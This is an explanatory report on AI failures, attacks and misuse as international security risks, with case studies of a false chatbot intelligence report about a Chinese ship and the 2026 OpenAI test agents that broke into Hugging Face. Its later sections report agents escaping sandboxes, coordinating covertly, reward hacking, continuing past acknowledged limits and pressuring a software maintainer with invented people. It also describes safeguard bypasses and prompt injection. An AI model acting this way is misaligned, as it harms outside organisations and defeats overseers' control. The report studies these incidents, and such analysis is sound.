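# Weaknesses of AI systems and misuse of AI as international security risks

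## How AI systems fail, are attacked and are misused

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can endanger international security because it fails, because someone attacks it, or because someone uses it to do harm. Failures and attacks both start from a weakness in the system, but misuse does not require one, since a fraudster or a foreign intelligence service can use software that works exactly as its makers intended. Engineers can correct a fault, but a state that suspects an attack will want to know who was responsible, and in the first hours of an incident it may have no way to tell a fault from an attack.

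### How a model learns, answers and acts

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. During pre-training, the model is given billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound and predicts something about them, such as the next word of a sentence. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model useful by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or that a checker can confirm as correct, and penalising the rest.

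A user types a request, or prompt, and the model computes a reply from the patterns it has learned. The model usually receives the prompt as part of a single longer text, which also contains the developer's standing instructions and any web page or document the user has asked about. It cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from a sentence in a document that merely looks like an instruction.

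An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Developers build one by connecting a model to software that lets it browse the web, run code or keep notes. The model proposes a step, and the software executes it and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. Bengio and colleagues consider failures by agents more dangerous than wrong answers in a chat, because people have fewer chances to step in before damage is done.

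Developers cannot fully specify in advance how an AI system will behave. Training optimises a stand-in for the goal they have in mind. Predicting the next word well, for example, only partly overlaps with being accurate and helpful. Written rules help up to a point. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its public description of how its models ought to behave because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address. Researchers also cannot simply read a model's behaviour off its weights. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, each piece of information is spread across many of them, and often nobody can trace how a given input led to a given output.

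Testing leaves gaps because nobody can try every input. Developers add safeguards, measures built into or around an AI system to stop it from helping with harmful acts. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers bypassed these safeguards by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense or in a language rare in the training data. They also cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored almost the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

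AI models with high average scores can still be unreliable, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions of a kind most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly on four tries each (16 answers in total) averaged 85.8 per cent.

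The errors must cluster on a few questions that the model repeatedly gets wrong, while most questions are safe. If errors were random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get sixteen in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). An ordinary user may never encounter one of the few unsafe questions, but an attacker can search for them and reuse them. The figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers concerned visual perception.

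### Two questions that sort the cases

A system weakness is any flaw or limit in an AI system that can cause harm, whether the system fails on its own or someone exploits the weakness. It helps to sort incidents by whether a hostile person was involved and, if so, whether the AI system was the target or the tool.

A safety failure is harmful behaviour by an AI system that no hostile person caused. In Britain, a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person, according to *safety and security are not the same*, a guest article on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). AI agents can do more damage than a camera. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes an agent on an online coding platform that deleted a company's live database in July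 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes.

User error is careless use by a well-meaning person, and it often occurs together with a safety failure. The failures that Bengio and colleagues list include legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents. The system fails by inventing the precedents, but a lawyer who files the brief without checking it also makes a mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such mistakes more likely.

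An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes the system misbehave, stop working or give up secrets. The OECD article lists a case in which someone allegedly fed fraudulent prompts to an automated trading agent, which then transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of its wallet. Attackers can also act indirectly. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in material an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. This works because the model receives everything as one run of text. In data poisoning, they plant material in the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as they want.

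Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, and it can occur even when the system works as designed. For example, the World Internet Conference notes that fraudsters have used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and trick people into paying fees or installing malicious software.

A single event can involve both an attack on one AI system and the misuse of another. In another case from the OECD article, criminals in China allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past a facial recognition system and commit financial fraud. The same system can also be both attacked and misused, as when a user talks a chatbot out of its safeguards and then has it write malicious code.

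The answers are not always clear. Some people feed a chatbot provocative input out of curiosity or for fun. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure of Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, to such input. Whether that input was hostile is a matter of judgment. The answer can also change as facts come in, so the OECD article calls for a clear way for investigators to reclassify an "AI safety incident" as an "AI security incident".

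### Safety, security and the trouble with the words

Other industries made a similar distinction long before AI. In aviation, chemicals and power supply, safety has traditionally meant protection from unintended harm, and security has meant protection from deliberate harm. Nuclear treaties also deal with the two separately. The reason is partly technical. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates it with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the receiver recomputes to check for errors caused by noise. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the text on purpose, because the attacker can compute a new one to match. The sender would instead need a code that depends on a secret key.

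Risk estimates also differ between accidents and attacks. Past frequencies are a fair guide to the risk of accidents. But Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that chance would trigger once in a million uses may occur every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. Security work therefore tends to focus on the worst case.

Security analysts commonly break a risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is someone with the will and the means to do harm. The vulnerability is a weakness that person can exploit, and the consequence is the damage if the attempt succeeds. A common shorthand multiplies them:

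risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the size of the loss. This shorthand is rough because attackers choose their targets, and greater vulnerability invites more attempts. Lin and colleagues use a similar scheme for AI, with an adversary, a vulnerability and an asset. The asset is whatever of value is at stake, such as the model's weights or the job it performs.

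Both versions need adjusting to fit a safety failure, since nobody is trying to do harm. The threat has to be replaced with a hazard, which Bengio and colleagues define as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Misuse needs a different adjustment because the AI system adds to the hostile person's means, while the vulnerability may lie elsewhere, for instance in a customer's trust in a familiar voice.

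The words "safety" and "security" have no settled meaning in AI. Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which makes voice-cloning fraud a safety problem. They use "security" to mean resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Lin and colleagues criticise the same broad usage of "safety" in the 2025 edition of the survey and would limit the term to unintended harm. In the OECD article, security is a branch of safety, but Qi and colleagues report that some security specialists treat safety as a branch of security.

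Much of this arises because the older distinction between safety and security combined two distinctions. One is based on intent, with accidents belonging to safety and hostile acts to security. The other, which Qi and colleagues put first, is based on direction, so that safety protects the world from the system and security protects the system from the world. Under both, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety problem and a thief copying a model's weights is a security problem. But misuse is a security problem under the first, because the harm is intended, and a safety problem under the second, because the harm flows from the system to the world.

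Lin and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. Their formal definition of AI security covers attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, but they also list deliberate misuse as a security threat, even though a fraudster who uses a voice cloner as designed attacks none of the three. They also apply "misuse" to an honest user who relies on false medical advice from a chatbot, which is a safety failure, perhaps with some user error.

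Confusing "safety" with "security" could have practical consequences. Qi and colleagues imagine researchers who call for "AI safety" rules and mean them to cover security, while the officials who draft the rules read the term more narrowly and leave security out. Asking whether anyone was hostile, and whether the AI system was the target or the tool, avoids this problem without settling what "safety" or "security" should mean.

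### When a risk is international

A risk is international if it can raise the chance of armed conflict, cross borders or damage relations between states, regardless of the size of the loss. The deleted database may have seriously harmed its owner without affecting anyone else.

AI can raise the chance of conflict through miscalculation, a decision about force or diplomacy based on a false picture of the situation. It can also contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which actions intensify a conflict without being meant to. A system that mistook a routine military exercise for preparations to attack might lead to either, as might a forged recording of a commander. General surveys of AI risk are of limited help here. For example, the World Internet Conference deliberately excluded military uses from its study.

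AI can also create risk without any single failure or hostile act, by changing incentives and relations between actors. This is called structural risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an example, though they do not use the term: a government that sees AI as strategically important may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers, especially if it believes other countries are doing without them. States have long used confidence-building measures, such as notifying each other of incidents, to counter this sort of mistrust and make misreading less likely.

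The easiest condition for a risk to meet is crossing borders. Companies build AI systems in one country and sell them in many, so the harm may occur outside the reach of the developer's regulators. Bengio and colleagues add that a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and that the United States and China together produced almost 89 per cent of the notable models of 2024. A flaw in one widely used model can therefore appear in several countries at once.

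Much smaller incidents can also damage relations between states. The World Internet Conference reports that since April 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded message campaigns that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior government officials. The impersonators wanted accounts, sensitive information and money, which looks like ordinary crime. But if someone used the same voice to call a foreign ministry during a dispute, it would be a diplomatic problem, even if the caller wanted only money.

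## A false AI report and a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving intelligence that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence was false, and the error came from a chatbot. CNN made the episode public on 18 September 2026, and nearly everything known about it comes from that story, Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

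### From a cargo list to a boarding party

An analyst at US Special Operations Command wrote the report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

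The military began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the closer examination. It would be useful to know, because it would be much more reassuring if officials found the error through a routine check rather than by luck.

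CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". Ornedo (2026) repeats the remark in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

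CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show how many of them made each claim. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third person said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the AI report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

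Retellings have made some details of CNN's report less clear. Ynet attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered the error, whereas CNN credited officials who were examining the analyst's work. The many articles about the ship are not independent confirmation of one another.

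The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN's questions, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told Ornedo only that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". Feng, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts but no government spokesman. Governments normally stay silent about intelligence matters, so this silence is weak evidence either way. The basic sequence of events seems reliable enough to reason from, but the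 claim that the incident nearly started a war is one person's opinion.

### How the error travelled

The chain began with a false output whose cause is unknown. Feng quotes the technology publication Ars Technica, which called the episode a case of "hallucinating AI", the usual term for a model producing a fluent statement with no basis in fact. That may be right, but nobody has published the chatbot's answer. The model could also have drawn a bad inference from genuine data, since many industrial goods have both nuclear and ordinary uses, or repeated a mistake in the intelligence it received.

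The second use of AI did more damage than it might appear to, because military readers take the standard format as a sign that trained people have weighed the sources. Schuler notes that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, described a related effect in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. When people write with AI, he said, "it washes away signals about who the author is", and readers lose context they need to judge the content. The clean report gave its readers less reason to ask questions than a rough draft by an unsure analyst might have.

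The claim then spread to more people without any new evidence. Planners could reasonably treat the question of the cargo as settled and turn to aircraft and boarding teams. By the time somebody went back to the underlying intelligence, the operation was close to starting.

A label on the report, or a rule requiring a second person to read the manifest before anyone planned an operation, might have stopped this chain of events much earlier. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, so that people can follow how a system reached its output. But according to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and different organisations were using different systems and safety procedures.

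Meanwhile the department was pushing to adopt AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give leading AI models to civilian and military personnel at all levels of classification, three million people according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials argued that the United States must not fall behind China. This competitive pressure is a structural risk of the sort that Bengio and colleagues described, and here it made a mistake about China more likely.

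None of the published accounts mentions a hacker, planted data or any intent to deceive. On that evidence, the incident was a safety failure, and also a user error if the analyst skipped a required check. The false information about the ship came from the American side, but American commanders had been worrying about adversaries. In August 2026 Frank Bradley, a special operations leader, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026).

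### What a boarding might have led to

The danger in this case is miscalculation. If American troops had boarded the ship and the Chinese government knew that the cargo was harmless, it would have had no innocent explanation for the raid and might well have taken it for a pretext or a deliberate challenge. Washington would probably have discounted a Chinese denial, because a guilty government would deny it too. The dispute could have escalated inadvertently, with each side responding sensibly to what it believed. In Feng's article, Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the two countries need ways to keep technical failures from turning into security crises, and that these need not involve sharing algorithms or military models. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced later that month is meant for roughly this problem.

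Still, a boarding would not necessarily have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. Beijing was furious and relations suffered, but nobody fired a shot. The 2026 case looks more dangerous, though nobody knows by how much, because American forces were already fighting in the region and were preparing an armed boarding rather than negotiating an inspection. The Yinhe affair also shows that American intelligence could be badly wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo long before chatbots existed.

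### Why most alarms about rare cargo are false

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A system flags 99 per cent of the ships that do, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those that don't. Over a million ships, the results would be:

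| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carries parts | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Does not | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are true, which is just under 1 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(parts | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

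An official who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may think the alarm is 99 per cent likely to be correct, but that estimate would be about a hundred times too high.

The chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of checked ships that carry such parts. If analysts run the system only on ships they have good reason to suspect, and 1 in 100 of those carries such parts, an alarm is right exactly half the time. The special operations analyst may have had a reason to pick this ship, so the one-in-a-hundred result is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the real report was true.

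Further independent checks help quickly. With the original base rate, a second system of the same quality that makes unrelated errors would raise the probability from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and a third would raise it to about 99 per cent. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, similarly told Feng that information should be checked against multiple sources. Using an AI system again to reformat the first answer does not raise the probability, but in the ship's case it made the claim look better supported than it was.

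Operators also cannot simply rely on how confident a system appears. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence, according to Air Force Times. The general who described the test blamed the training data. The system is old by AI standards, so it is weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but operators still need to test confidence scores against results before acting on them.

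### The Patriot shootings of 2003

American forces had faced a deadly version of this problem during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

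A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

Base rates played a part here too. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, in an area with up to 60 Patriot batteries. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

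The Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, rather than learning from data as a chatbot does. Its crews also had far less time than an intelligence analyst normally has. In each case, though, a person was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes and had little independent means, or little inclination, to do so.

### How readily people accept a machine's answer

The Patriot deaths are often cited as examples of automation bias, but it takes experiments, not accidents, to measure how common the bias is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, after which they could change their answers.

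In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The experiment did not test soldiers or chatbots, but if the findings hold for both, giving three million people AI tools and brief training could move many of them into that middle group.

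Training does not reliably solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the other group. The trial was small, but its participants, like the analyst, were professionals working in their own field.

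Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton business school, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants answered short puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with people working alone, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Rewards for correct answers, together with feedback, reduced the effect without removing it. Shaw and Nave called this reliance on the chatbot "cognitive surrender", and Defense One used the term when it reported their work.

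A chatbot can also mislead by agreeing too readily. Batista and Griffiths (2026), at Princeton, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Participants given examples drawn without bias found the rule about five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot, which tended to offer examples that fitted what they already believed. The chatbot's users still became more confident. A chatbot could similarly reinforce an analyst's existing suspicion of a ship, though no account of the 2026 case describes what the analyst believed beforehand.

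These experiments apply mainly to the analyst. Their participants knew when they were dealing with a machine, but the officers who planned the boarding apparently didn't. Those officers placed ordinary trust in what looked like a colleague's work, so teaching every officer to be sceptical of AI would have been little use.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to United Nations and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. Suspicion soon fell on AI. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir that included Anthropic's model Claude. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, more than 120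 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped identify the school as a target.

Investigators found that American records still listed the building, which had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as a naval facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement was years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

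The United States had made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said their databases did not list the embassy at its current address. The bombing caused a serious crisis with China.

AI may still have contributed to the deaths in Minab. A system that proposes hundreds of targets leaves people less time to review each one, and it is unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. However, former military officials told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", according to Air Force Times, and pointed to out-of-date data that people had fed into Maven. Their explanation fits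 the findings about the database, but it does not show whether the pace of AI-assisted targeting made a proper review less likely.

To blame AI for a military error, an investigator would want a record of what the system produced, evidence that people relied on it, and some reason to think they would not have made the same mistake without it. For the ship, CNN's sources gave second-hand accounts of what the chatbot produced and of people relying on it. It is plausible that the mistake would not have happened without the chatbot, because the misidentification reportedly began there. For the school, the false record existed before anyone connected a language model to Maven, and no published evidence shows that the model selected the building.

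The distinction affects what a government should fix. A better chatbot, or a rule that analysts must label its work, might have stopped the false report about the ship earlier. Neither would have put the 2019 note about the school into the database that commanders used. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more AI for that job, such as a tool that automatically compares target lists with public maps and flags schools for a person to check.

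## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Unlike in the case of the Chinese ship, where people acted on a machine's mistake and had a last chance to check it, the agents took the harmful steps themselves. The two companies needed another week to work out whose agents they were.

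### Out of the test and into another company

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to have no open internet access, but could install software from an internal store that was connected to the internet.

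According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got online on 8 July by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that store. They also used the store as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three came from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They found that roughly 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

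On 9 July an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and the agents later used it as a base. The next day one of them found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July the agents spread through Hugging Face's internal systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of source code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

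*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets that its users download.

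### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring software that uses AI to detect suspicious patterns, and shut the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described an attack by an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. By then the company had gone to the police and had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

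On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity in their own network, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of research computers. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

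OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. When heavy agent traffic crashed the software store on 4 July, security staff rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was. As with the analyst's note about the school in Minab, the people making the decision lacked information that someone else in the organisation had.

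Luck may also have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

After the break-in, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused part of its training work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever models this capable use software tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

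### Reward hacking

OpenAI attributes much of the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher reward or makes the reward easier to get. Its simplest example is an old boat-racing game in which the designers wanted a fast lap but rewarded points, so an AI player learned to circle, collecting the same targets, and never finished the race. In ExploitGym, OpenAI wanted to know whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw, and it measured this by whether the agent produced the flag.

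The temptation is greatest when a task cannot be done. Suppose a pass scores 1. An agent that stops and reports the task as impossible scores *s*. An agent that cheats passes with probability *c*, and is caught with probability *d*, at a penalty of *k*. Cheating then has the higher expected score whenever

c − d × k > s

If stopping earns nothing and nobody penalises cheating, both *s* and *k* are zero, and even a 1 per cent chance of success makes cheating better than stopping. On a solvable task, cheating would also have to be better than an honest attempt.

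Before July, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, nobody can break in through the specified flaw.

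A test does not normally change a model's weights, so the agents had literally nothing to gain in July. They were applying habits from training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and network settings had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the training had then reinforced them. OpenAI's remedy is to use graders that reward a model for stopping safely and that assess how it completed a task as well as whether it did, which in effect raises *s* and *k*.

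The investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' aim. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked, because the agents had found a way to compute the flags within hours. The agents had read a public paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check on how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the break-in could not have improved any score. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better supported because they had the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had mostly records of commands.

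### A faulty test or a model that ignored its limits

One interpretation is that the test setup was to blame. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards, left a path to the internet through shared software, and did not run its monitors on these tests. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, compared the test in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) to telling a student in a locked room to do bad things and then leaving for the weekend. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. It also says that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

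The other reading is that the models pursued the task past limits they had evidently noticed. The instructions limited agents to the specified flaw. One agent wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Another hesitated because its task did not cover real infrastructure, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took the post as permission. A few agents refused, one of them calling the activity "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

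The second reading explains more. A badly built test accounts for the opportunity and some of the pressure, but agents that stayed within their instructions would have done no harm in it. The evidence is limited because Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. But they worried that its summaries were too favorable to the agents, and if they were, the case for the second reading would be stronger.

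### The other laboratories

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in six runs dating back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

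The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated, then published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased test model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That seems fair for most of what happened, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, even though it reasoned in two of its runs that the real company must be part of the exercise.

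Meta's case became public on 5 August, according to a letter from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asking the company for answers. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company during a test. Irregular had also run that test, and told Reuters that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The News. OpenAI then reported that its models had also got online through a faulty Irregular test. These cases are therefore weak evidence that several laboratories independently made the same mistake, and better evidence that one contractor's error can affect several of them.

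Frontier Security, an American firm, reported in early August that Kimi K3, a model developed by the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a test environment. Moonshot itself disclosed nothing. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) places the test in Britain, but it-daily's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes Security Sandbox* describes a test that only used software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Someone had left network connections open, and the model found them and downloaded the official files for the test. No outside organisation suffered direct harm.

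AISI had an incident of its own. Press accounts sometimes treat its figure of 10 runs out of 122 as the result of a study of misbehaviour, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability. The institute was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. They then found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The published numbers give this breakdown:

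| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

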